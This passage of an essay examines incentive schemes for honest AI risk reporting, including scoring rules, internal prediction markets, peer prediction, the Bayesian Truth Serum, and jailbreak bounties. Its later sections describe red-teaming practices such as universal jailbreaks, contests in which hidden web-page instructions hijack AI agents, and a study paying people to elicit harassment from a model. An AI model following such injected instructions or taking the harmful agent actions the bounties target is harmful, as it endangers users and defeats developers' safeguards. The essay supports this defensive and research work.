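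The bias also appeared when people had to estimate a probability they hadn't been told, as real forecasters do. When people estimated their own chance of winning an arithmetic contest without seeing the odds, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women who performed equally well. Among people who saw the odds, the difference was only 4 points and not statistically significant. If AI staff moved their forecasts towards 50% in the same way, they would overstate small risks and understate large ones, and a developer comparing two models would underestimate the difference in their risk.

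These results are a reason to explain scoring rules carefully, but they don't show that paying for accuracy is useless. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and improper rules produced better reports than no payment. In their own study, a short verbal description of the procedure, without the table of odds, kept false reports at 24.5%. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the tendency to shift reports towards 50%, though 32.5% of reports were still false. It helped students who did well on a test of careful reasoning the most. AI researchers would probably work out the odds even if their employer didn't provide them, so a calculator and some practice rounds may suit them better than a vague description.

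### Paying for investigation

An honest forecaster may still know very little. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) therefore look for the proper scoring rule that gives people the strongest incentive to investigate before they report. With the maximum payment fixed, they compare what a forecaster expects to earn with and without investigating.

Suppose everyone starts with a 20% estimate of the risk, and the lead would learn from two weeks of testing that it is really either 5% or 35%, with equal probability. Under the $10,000 quadratic rule, the lead expects to earn $8,400 without the tests and $8,625 with them, an extra $225 for two weeks of work.

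The best rule for this purpose is a bet around the starting estimate. The lead says whether the risk is above or below 20%. "Above" pays $10,000 if an incident occurs, and "below" pays $2,500 if none does. A lead who has done no testing expects $2,000 from either answer. If tests put the risk at 35%, the lead answers "above" and expects $3,500. If they put it at 5%, the lead answers "below" and expects $2,375. The average is $2,937.50, so testing raises the lead's expected pay by $937.50, about four times as much as before. The developer's expected bill is about a third of what it was, but the developer learns only whether the risk is above or below 20%. It could add a small quadratic payment to get the lead's exact estimate.

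The developer has to know the starting estimate to set up this bet. Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule in particular cases, but comes within a constant factor of the best that a designer who doesn't know the starting estimate can achieve. When people must forecast several things at once, they suggest that the designer let them investigate everything and then choose the one forecast that will determine their pay. If a red-teamer studies ten kinds of harm and finds strong evidence about only one, choosing that forecast preserves the reward for the discovery, which averaging ten scores would dilute.

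Yingkai Li later applied similar reasoning to investment firms in *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (Keppo and Li, 2025). In its model, a junior analyst investigates a possible deal and advises the firm to invest or pass. The firm can't see how hard the analyst worked or what the analyst found. If it pays only for investments that do well, an analyst who finds bad news has nothing to gain by advising against the deal. The firm should therefore also pay the analyst for advising against deals that turn out badly.

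Keppo and Li prove that the firm never needs more than two sizes of bonus, with no payment otherwise. One size is enough if good and bad deals are equally likely, their returns mirror each other, and higher returns are stronger evidence of a good deal. The firm then pays the bonus when the analyst advised investing and the return was very high, or advised passing and the return was very low. It pays nothing for middling results because they are weak evidence of whether the analyst was right.

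In one numerical example, a deal returns zero, one or two times the money invested. An analyst paid the best fixed share of returns, one twelfth, works enough to be right 75% of the time. An analyst paid a bonus of one sixth of the investment when an extreme result confirms their advice, whether for or against the deal, works enough to be right every time. The firm's return after paying the analyst rises from 1.008 to 1.1 times its investment, an increase of about 9%. These figures come from a model, and nobody has yet shown that analysts in real firms respond this way.

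A share of returns resembles the equity that AI developers give their staff, since the value of that equity depends on how launches turn out and not on what the holder advised. Under the alternative, a developer would pay a red-team lead for a justified "do not release" as well as for a justified "release". Because severe incidents are unlikely, the two bonuses should differ, much like the $10,000 and $2,500 in the bet above. It is harder to decide when a warning was justified. Keppo and Li assume that the firm eventually sees how a declined deal performed, for instance because a competitor funded it. They argue that the firm could do almost as well without this assumption, but a developer that shelves a model has no such competitor to watch.

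### Prizes for the best forecaster

Organizations rarely pay every forecaster according to a proper score, because it is simpler to rank people and reward the winners. The Good Judgment Project, a large tournament on world politics, gave the top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. A single large prize also attracts more attention than many small payments, but it undermines the incentive to report honestly.

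A prize for the better quadratic score can reward a forecaster for misreporting. Suppose one of two competing red-teamers believes the risk of an incident is 20% and the other believes it is 10%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if an incident occurs, which that person considers 20% likely. By reporting 9% instead, the same person wins if no incident occurs, which they consider 80% likely. Such a contest could push forecasts below the developer's release threshold even if nobody stood to gain from the release. Promotions and public praise can have the same effect if they go only to the forecaster with the best record.

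Competitors do exploit this. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Witkowski and colleagues quote him explaining that he modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

They prove that no contest without some randomness can always make honesty the strictly best choice. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With n competitors, each one's chance of winning is

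(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

Competitors can't influence each other's scores, so they best raise their chance of winning the prize by maximizing their own expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, that means reporting honestly. The chances always add up to 100%, so the organizer awards exactly one prize.

With so few forecasts, the lottery is nearly a coin toss. If both red-teamers report honestly, the one who believes the probability is 20% expects a 50.5% chance of winning. Reporting 9% would reduce that chance to 49.9%, so the incentive to be honest seems weak. Witkowski and colleagues address this by running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This version preserves the incentive for honesty only if news about one event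 wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another. Incidents at an AI developer often fail that condition, because several products may run on the same model and share its flaws.

### Prediction markets inside companies

A prediction market combines many people's forecasts into one price. Traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the share price indicates how likely they think the event is. If few people trade, a seller may have trouble finding a buyer. The economist Robin Hanson solved this with the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, under which an automated market maker always accepts a trade.

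The market maker starts with a probability, and each trader may move it. Someone who moves it from q to y receives

b × ln(y / q) if the event happens, or

b × ln((1 − y) / (1 − q)) if it doesn't

where b sets the size of the stakes. This is the logarithmic score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. A person who trades once can't change the old one, and so does best by moving the market to their true belief. If the market stands at 10% and b is $1,000, a red-teamer who believes 20% moves it to 20%. That earns $693 if an incident occurs and costs $118 if none does, for an expected profit of about $44. The sponsor in effect pays for the improvement between the first probability and the last. Starting from 10%, it can lose at most $2,303 if an incident occurs, however many people trade.

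The best evidence on such markets comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which studied Google, Ford and a conglomerate that the paper's 2013 draft names as Koch Industries. Google opened its markets to all employees and mostly asked whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford let staff with relevant expertise predict weekly car sales and the appeal of new features. Koch invited 58 people to forecast things like commodity prices, and 57 took part. The rewards were small. Google raffled $10,000 in prizes each quarter, with more tickets for traders who had done better. Ford gave away a few $100 gift certificates, and Koch's only reward was publicity for its best traders.

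The markets were more accurate than the experts at all three companies. The comparison at Ford was the most demanding, because its experts produced official sales forecasts that the company used to plan production. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', but with such a small sample, a difference this large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the markets were compared with rougher estimates that experts had made when they wrote the questions.

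Prediction markets can also bring bad news to senior management. According to the draft, Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily against the hire. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Management changed its plans for the team and filled the post that quarter.

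Google's traders were nevertheless too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time, which depended on the employees. People working on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. They may have wanted to impress management or sincerely overrated their colleagues. Experienced programmers at headquarters were less optimistic and earned higher returns by trading against them, and the bias had disappeared by the end of the period. When Google's share price rose 2%, the prices of good outcomes also rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, but this effect faded within two days. A safety market among employees with large equity holdings might have similar swings.

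Google's correction depended on having many well-informed traders outside each project. The company left some goals out of its markets because too few employees were allowed to know about them, and the same is often true of an unreleased AI model. If only the red team and the launch team could trade, they might share a bias that nobody would bet against. Markets on routine incidents in products already in use would be easier to open to many employees, and would settle often enough for traders to learn from their mistakes.

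Most companies that tried internal prediction markets have dropped them. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland reviewed the markets' record in 2021 for the lending company Upstart and advised against adopting one, except for limited uses. Google's original market had ended after its main advocates left, though the company later started another. The reviewers were much more confident that markets fail to catch on than about why. They suspected that markets fail because good questions are hard to write, the software takes too much work to maintain, and accurate prices embarrass people who need to defend a plan. A launch manager might well object if a market publicly showed a 20% chance of a severe incident.

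Employees can also bet on public markets, where the incentives are much worse for the developer. Hively (2026), in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, reported that US authorities had charged a Google employee with insider trading, alleging that he used company data to win over $1 million on the betting platform Polymarket. A red-teamer who bet on a public market that a model would cause an incident would profit most by hiding the danger until the bet was placed, and would then lose money if a warning led the developer to fix the problem. An internal market with small prizes creates much less of this temptation, and the developer can see the price while there is still time to act.

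## The case for scoring reporters against one another

A developer can pay for accuracy only once it knows the outcome, and it never learns the outcome if the forecast stops the release. A bonus paid after a catastrophe is also worth little. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee who has to estimate the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. The firm can pay for an accurate answer only if it survives, so the employee does best to say zero. Other judgements, such as whether a model's safeguards are good enough, can't be checked against any outcome.

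Usually, though, several people have tested the same system. Peer prediction compares their answers, so the developer can pay them as soon as everyone has reported.

The simplest way to score reporters against one another would be to pay them for giving the same answer, but this encourages them to guess what most others will say. Lehmann describes an online game in which two strangers label a picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other player will, has a better chance of scoring by typing "lynx". A red-teamer who has noticed a subtle flaw would have the same reason to leave it out of a report.

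### Predicting a colleague's report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) presents a way to reward an unusual answer. The method was meant for product reviews and academic refereeing, but the paper's numerical example also works for red-teaming.

Suppose a model's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak, and each red-teamer tries a separate set of attacks. Strong safeguards hold against 85% of red-teamers, and weak ones against 45%. A red-teamer who breaks through should now be about 79% sure that the safeguards are weak, but should still see a 54% chance that they held for a colleague. If the developer paid red-teamers for agreeing with each other, this one would report that the safeguards held.

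Miller and colleagues would have the developer turn each report into a forecast of what a colleague will report. A report of "failed" becomes a forecast of a 54% chance that the colleague reports "held", and a report of "held" raises that chance to 71%, which is what a red-teamer who didn't break through should believe. The developer then picks a colleague and scores the forecast against that person's report with a proper scoring rule, here the logarithmic one.

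| Own report | Score if the colleague reports "held" | Score if the colleague reports "failed" | Average for someone who broke through | Average for someone who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 | −0.66 |
| "Held" | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 | −0.60 |

Both kinds of red-teamer earn the most on average by telling the truth, provided they expect their colleague to be honest too. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The red-teamers don't have to calculate anything, since they only report what they saw. The developer can add a fixed sum so that nobody owes money, and can multiply the scores to pay for more careful testing.

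The developer does need to know the probabilities in the example. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. A film website has many of these, but a developer with a new kind of model may not. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that a reporter's own observation must help predict the colleague's report, or honesty earns nothing extra. It also notes that honesty is only one of several possible equilibria, some of which may pay better.

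In the table, if all the red-teamers report "held" whatever they saw, each scores −0.34 every time. If they are all honest, they average about −0.63. The agreement that scores best is therefore to say the model is safe. Miller and colleagues would make such agreements harder by waiting until all the reports are in before randomly choosing the colleague each red-teamer is scored against, and by sending an outside expert to investigate suspicious patterns.

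### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published a method that doesn't require the organizer to know the probabilities. The *Bayesian Truth Serum* asks everyone two questions: what is your answer, and what share of the others will give each answer? The score has two parts:

information score = ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)

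The average in the first line is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of red-teamers say a model can do a dangerous task, and the average prediction was that 15% would. "Yes" was twice as common as people expected, so everyone who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, while everyone who said no scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. For the second part, a red-teamer who predicted exactly 30% scores zero, the maximum, while a prediction of 15% scores −0.07 and one of 5% scores −0.32.

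The people who said yes were in the minority but earned more. The scoring method works because people should treat their own observation as evidence about what others have seen. A red-teamer who breaks through a model's safeguards should expect more break-ins than colleagues who failed will, and so should expect those colleagues to predict too few. In the earlier example, with a large group of honest red-teamers, telling the truth instead of lying gains an average of 0.34 points for someone who broke through and 0.38 for someone who didn't.

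Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) show in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* that in the honest equilibrium, the scores also rank people by how much probability they gave to the true state of the world. A developer could thus find out which of its red-teamers were best informed without learning the truth. The proof assumes infinitely many respondents who started with the same beliefs, but Cvitanić and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately for large groups.

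The method does not rule out collusion. When the two parts of the score have equal weight, a group's scores always add up to zero. A group that unanimously answers no, and predicts that it will, therefore earns the same total as an honest group and does less work.

### Pricing government indemnity from a survey

An AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer or insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make developers careful enough. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that governments indemnify developers against such disasters and charge them in advance. Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. The US government already indemnifies nuclear power operators, but it based their fees on a plant's maximum power output, so those fees gave operators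 no reason to be careful once they had built the plant.

A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. To estimate the probabilities, it would survey experts, including the developers, about once a year and pay them under the Bayesian Truth Serum. It might ask how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within a given period. A developer could reveal what its private test results imply about the risk without handing over the results. Developers would also learn from the questions which risks they had to reduce to lower their fees.

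Developers would want to report low risks to pay lower fees. Trout suggests that the government could either raise the survey payments until they outweigh the fee or ignore a developer's own estimate when calculating that developer's fee. Under the second rule, developers would all save money if they agreed to report low numbers, but the agreement would be unstable because each could break it and raise its competitors' fees at no cost to itself. The rule also gives every developer a reason to exaggerate risks, since a competitor with higher fees has less money to spend on its next model.

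Trout would have independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents, so that honesty is the expected behaviour. This protects the average estimate from the developers, but independent experts know little about unreleased models. An employee who has seen an alarming internal test has no reason to think that outsiders have seen anything similar, and so no reason to expect the alarming answer to be more common than people predict. The scheme might therefore miss the private information it is meant to collect.

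Trout would fine collusion heavily and pay modest rewards to people who expose it. He would also bar participants from surveying other experts shortly before the government does, because the method depends on people predicting others' answers from their own knowledge of the risk. Trout acknowledges that the Bayesian Truth Serum needs more testing.

### Experiments with the truth serum

In 2012, Prelec and two colleagues published a test of the method on people with something to hide. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. The survey was anonymous, and 2,155 responded. The researchers promised all of them a donation to charity, but told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, according to a scoring method published in *Science*.

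| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary survey | Admitted it, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting some of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Omitting some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the increases for unexpected findings and early stopping were statistically significant after correcting for the ten practices tested. Nobody knew how many of the psychologists had done these things, so the higher figures indicate more honest answers only if people rarely confess to something they haven't done. That assumption seems safe for falsifying data.

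In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked participants which names and terms they recognized from a list. They had invented a third of the items, so they could catch people lying. According to Lehmann's account of the experiments, people who earned money for every item they claimed to recognize claimed many more invented ones, but the truth serum almost eliminated this effect. Red-teamers paid for each flaw they report have a similar temptation. In another experiment, people who were really giving money away donated 44% of their earnings. People who only had to say what they would donate said 77% without the truth serum and 47% with it.

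Most participants in these studies never learned how the scoring worked. The researchers assured them that honest answers would earn the most, which Lehmann calls the *intimidation method*. It tends to make answers slightly more accurate, but it might work equally well without a scoring formula. The assurance is not strictly true, because honest answers earn the most only if the other participants are honest too. The researchers in the psychologists' survey evidently expected some lies, since they asked how many offenders would deny what they had done.

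One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments gave no such assurance. Participants saw their score after every question and gradually claimed fewer invented items. Lehmann considers this weak evidence that the scoring itself has an effect. AI researchers would look up the formula, so an assurance alone would probably not work on them for long.

### Groups that agree on a useless answer

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) fully explained the payments to players and observed what they did. They recruited over 3,000 online workers for a game about children collecting Halloween sweets. Each group of players visited one of two houses, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player based on that player's claim and the others'. Players couldn't talk to each other, but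 they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each group played 20 or 30 rounds together.

Under one payment rule, an honest group averaged $0.91 per player per round. If everyone always named the same sweet, each player earned $1.20 or $1.50, depending on the sweet. Under rules of this kind, most players learned to coordinate on one sweet, so their claims contained no information about the house.

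Gao and colleagues also designed rules for groups of four that made unanimous claims less profitable. Under one of them, players earned $0.15 each if they all named the same sweet, and an average of $0.50 if they were honest. This stopped players from making unanimous claims, but it didn't make them honest. By contrast, in 411 single-player games, where pay didn't depend on anyone else's claims, most players were consistently honest.

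The experiment made cheating unusually easy. Players had many rounds to learn, and the rules explicitly allowed them to claim either sweet. Telling the truth also took no effort, so the experiment couldn't test the main weakness of fixed payments, which is that they give people no reason to work. That weakness matters for risk reporting because finding out whether a model is dangerous takes weeks. In an experiment by Baillon and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, participants could do a tedious extra task to learn more before they answered. Those paid under a form of peer prediction did the task more often than those on fixed pay, but less often than those paid for being right.

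Peer scoring has done better when the peers were outsiders with a reason to be accurate. Lehmann describes a trial by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts on ten questions. One group earned a fixed sum, a second was paid for accuracy against the true outcomes, and a third was paid for how close they came to the predictions of a separate panel of superforecasters. The third group was clearly more accurate than the first and almost as accurate as the second. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) likewise found that online polls with peer-prediction payments performed about as well as prediction markets.

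### Small teams with the same employer

A developer's red team differs from the large crowd of strangers that the theory assumes. Its members discuss their results every day, and they should, because that helps them find more flaws. They can therefore easily agree on what to report, or just learn what the others will say. Trout's ban on consulting other participants would make little sense for people working on the same tests.

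Reporters on the same team also tend to want the same thing. Lehmann notes that the usual models assume reporters don't care what happens to their information. If every member of the team owns shares that will gain value from a release, falsely reporting that "the safeguards held" pays more than any other lie under Miller and colleagues' method, and it also raises the share price. Miller and colleagues note that an organizer can overcome a conflict of interest by multiplying the scores. In their example, a red-teamer who broke through the safeguards gains only 0.069 points by admitting it. To outweigh the $50,000 that the red-team lead would earn from an on-time release, the developer would have to pay about $725,000 per point, and the lead's pay would then vary by some $650,000 depending on what a colleague reported.

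If most of the team has decided to report "held", a member who reports "failed" scores −0.62 instead of the −0.34 they would get for going along. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, if one of ten red-teamers says yes and the average prediction was 15%, the dissenter scores ln(0.10/0.15) = −0.41, while the other nine score 0.06 each. The dissenter scores higher than the others only if the team expected fewer than one in ten to say yes. The score is the same whether the dissenter is mistaken or is the only person who speaks the language in which an attack works.

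Miller and colleagues discuss another danger, the yes-man, who has some idea of what the boss thinks and reports that instead of his own view. If the developer scores red-teamers' reports against the launch manager's, the red-teamers will earn more by repeating the manager's opinion.

Contract red-teamers are a better match. A developer could ask many of them, who have never met, to judge the same transcripts, and compare each person's judgement with that of another chosen at random. It could score its own red-team lead against a panel of outside evaluators who own no shares in the company, as in Karger and colleagues' trial. The lead would then want to predict what well-informed outsiders will conclude, and their conclusion is close to the truth unless the lead knows something they don't.

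### Methods for small groups and against collusion

Since 2012 economists and computer scientists have adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, which originally needed a large group, to work with as few as three people. The first adaptations handled only yes-or-no questions, and later ones allowed more answers. These adaptations don't stop three colleagues from agreeing on their answers beforehand.

Other methods use several tasks to make blanket agreement unprofitable. Two red-teamers judge the same attack, and each also judges an attack that the other hasn't seen. The developer pays them if they agree about the shared attack, and subtracts the same amount if their judgements of the two different attacks match. If both call everything safe, their judgements match in both cases and they earn nothing. With the probabilities from the earlier example, honest red-teamers agree about a shared attack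 62.5% of the time and about different attacks 54.5% of the time, so they earn an average of 8% of the payment.

Reporters could still cheat by agreeing to call every long transcript dangerous and every short one safe. They would then match perfectly on the shared attack but only sometimes on the others, without reading anything. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes examined this kind of coordination by simulating several payment methods on three million grades that students on the online course platform edX had given each other. Because the grades already existed, such simulations can't show how students would have graded if their pay had depended on the grades they gave. Lehmann concludes that no method is fully collusion-proof. Even the most sophisticated ones can't distinguish a group of honest people from a group that has agreed to report the opposite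 of what it sees.

*Choice-matching* pairs a question that can't be checked with a related one that soon can be. A developer might ask its staff whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe within 30 years, and how likely a severe incident is within 90 days. Each person's pay would depend partly on the accuracy of their own 90-day forecast and partly on the accuracy of the forecasts from everyone who gave the same answer about catastrophe. People who worry about both should want to be grouped with others who do. This is easier to explain than the truth serum, but it works only if everyone sees the same connection between the questions. In a Warsaw study that paired solar panels with reforestation, 54% of respondents to a check survey thought people who supported one would tend to support the other, and as many as 25% thought the reverse.

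### Scoring the answers of AI models

Researchers have used peer prediction to evaluate AI models on questions that people can't easily check. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which may be weaker than they are, predicts one model's answer with the help of another's. An answer scores higher the more it improves the prediction, on the theory that honest and informative answers are better guides to what others will say. A developer could score written risk reports the same way, by measuring how much each red-teamer's report helps a model predict what the others wrote.

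In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) tested how well scores of this kind distinguish pairs of faithful answers from pairs in which one answer is faithful and the other is flawed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their methods reached between 0.64 and 0.77. A score like that could help someone choose which reports to reread, but a red-teamer whose bonus depended on it would often lose money for an honest report.

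## The case for paying for confirmed findings

Peer scoring can penalize a red-teamer who has found something nobody else on the team has seen. But if the red-teamer can demonstrate the flaw, the developer can rerun the attack and pay if it works, instead of comparing opinions. It can do this even if the finding stops the release, because the attack still works on the test system. Bounties and contest prizes work this way, as do whistleblower awards, though more slowly.

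### How checking removes the reason to lie

Suppose a developer offers $50,000 for a certain kind of attack. A red-teamer who has found a real one, and thinks it has a 95% chance of passing the check, has an expected payment of $47,500 for reporting it. If a red-teamer fakes one and thinks the checkers have a one in a thousand chance of accepting it, the expected payment is $50, which hardly covers the time it takes to write a convincing report. The developer doesn't have to know what either person believes, wait for an incident or ask a colleague. It does need accurate checkers, particularly if the bounty is large, because a fake would be worth $500 if they accepted one in a hundred.

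A bounty also encourages people to search for flaws, although most searches fail. In the first bounty programme for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to break its rules across a whole set of questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more searching, and none found one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in a later public challenge, in which four teams shared $55,000. The average was about $162 per participant and most received nothing, so someone who needs a steady income would prefer a wage.

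### Current bounties and prizes

The highest payments are for ordinary software vulnerabilities. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI had more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws. The bonuses partly reward clear reports and repeat contributors.

Reports of dangerous behaviour by the models themselves earn less. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. In July, OpenAI doubled the top reward in its separate biology programme to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The figures for Anthropic and Google come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

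| Programme | What counts | Top payment | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in its software | $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked AI agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account bans | $7,500 | Public programme |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
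| Anthropic, jailbreaks | New jailbreaks that obtain detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 | Accepted or invited experts who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of user data, theft of a model | $20,000 | Public programme |

Developers also sponsor contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants hid instructions in web pages or forum posts to hijack AI agents that read them. Gray Swan also runs private contests for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements, sometimes using models without their usual safeguards. The best performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, so an open contest can find people a developer would probably not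 have hired. But attacks on agents take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did, and Gray Swan's chief executive says fewer people are now able and willing to do the work.

The company that pays a bounty usually also judges the reports. OpenAI's own safety and security teams sort submissions, and the company decides how much to pay. Its biology programme leaves less room for dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt to produce answers to all five test questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. But the terms also put every prompt, response, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement, so a participant who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a finding could not publish it as proof.

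The forum post counts only six rewarded reports in OpenAI's safety programme and gives the recent average payment as $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already robust. However, OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why, so outsiders can't rule out that it judges reports too strictly.

Rewards can be hard to predict when nobody agrees on how serious a flaw is. Anthropic has published a proposed severity scale for jailbreaks and invited researchers to submit jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that could help with cyberattacks. A shared scale would let researchers estimate the payment before doing the work and make it easier to notice when a developer underpaid.

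### Flaws that bounties leave out

OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, and Google doesn't pay for getting a model to produce forbidden content. When OpenAI opened its first security bounty in 2023, it explained that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). OpenAI still reserves the top reward in its current safety programme for reports that include clear steps for reducing the problem. A red-teamer who finds a danger but doesn't know how to fix it may therefore earn less, although the developer needs to know about that danger at least as much as one that comes with a fix.

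Rare failures are another gap. The forum post calls OpenAI's 50% success threshold for hijacking an agent far too high. The threshold does make findings easy to check. If an attack works half the time, a checker who tries it seven times has a 99% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the checker needs 459 attempts for the same chance. But if a million users' agents each came across that attack once, it would succeed about 10,000 times. Developers can automate many of these attempts, so they could accept much less reliable attacks, at least where each attempt costs little.

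Bounties also do little for people whose evidence isn't an attack. An employee may know that the company skipped a required test or that nobody reads a monitoring system's alerts. The red-team lead's 20% forecast is not a confirmed flaw either. Since these programmes recruit outsiders, they mostly reward people who can see only the product.

Some bounties pay for findings before a system is released, when they can still change the release decision rather than only limit the damage. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

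### Paying red-teamers for novelty

If a bounty is based only on how harmful a finding is, many red-teamers may keep using the attack that worked last time. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) proposes that rewards rise with both the harm and the novelty of a finding. An independent organizer would recruit separate groups to search for attacks and to judge them, and the developer would pay. Each successful attack would cost the developer money, giving it a reason to test its model thoroughly beforehand.

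The same three researchers later tested the novelty payment in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025). They recruited 521 people for one experiment and 554 for another through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant had three chats with a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and tried to make it produce harassing messages. An automated moderation tool scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. A second program calculated a novelty score from the difference in meaning between the reply and the most similar earlier reply.

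About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus in proportion to it. The others saw both scores and earned a bonus in proportion to the harassment score multiplied by the novelty score. The novelty score ran from 0 to 1 in the first experiment, so it could only reduce their pay, and from 1 to 2 in the second, so it could only raise it. For example, a reply with a harassment score of 0.8 earned 80% of the basic bonus without novelty pay. If it was fairly similar to earlier replies, it might earn 24% under the first novelty rule (0.8 × 0.3) and 104% under the second (0.8 × 1.3).

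The researchers wanted replies that were both harmful and new, so they scored each group on harassment multiplied by novelty, using the best reply from each chat, averaged for each participant. Novelty pay lowered this score in both experiments (p = 0.025 and p = 0.037). Participants who earned it were less successful at producing harassment, and their best replies were only slightly more novel, which was not a statistically significant difference. They sent about as many messages as the others, so they don't seem to have simply given up.

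Novelty pay did get people to explore. Their messages covered different topics from the other group's, and a slightly wider range of them, but the model's replies were not consistently more diverse. Among replies above a harassment threshold, those the novelty group got were significantly more novel at every threshold the researchers tried. At some thresholds, the novelty group also did better on the combined measure.

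The cost comparison depended on the pay scale. For the same total bonus, the novelty group produced more novel harassment than the other group in the first experiment and less in the second. The saving in the first experiment came partly from the formula, which paid the novelty group less for the same reply.

Rehse and colleagues think that most participants already found it hard to elicit harassment and could not pursue two goals at once. They suggest having people look for new topics first and attack the model afterwards. A developer could also pay a novelty bonus only for findings above a minimum severity. Professional red-teamers might handle both goals better than the participants, who spent about 35 minutes on the task, and a modern model would be harder to break than the one in the experiment. The study is therefore better evidence about how a payment formula can confuse people than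 about how much novelty a developer should expect for its money.

### Awards for reporting broken laws

An employee who knows that a manager skipped a test can't claim a bounty, but may be able to claim a whistleblower award if the company broke the law. The oldest large US scheme is the False Claims Act of 1863, which lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, a company that defrauded the government. The court keeps the suit secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower generally receives 15–25% of the proceeds if the department takes over the suit and 25–30% if it doesn't.

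The Justice Department reported that in fiscal year 2025, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits, and all settlements and judgments under the act totaled more than $6.8 billion, also a record.

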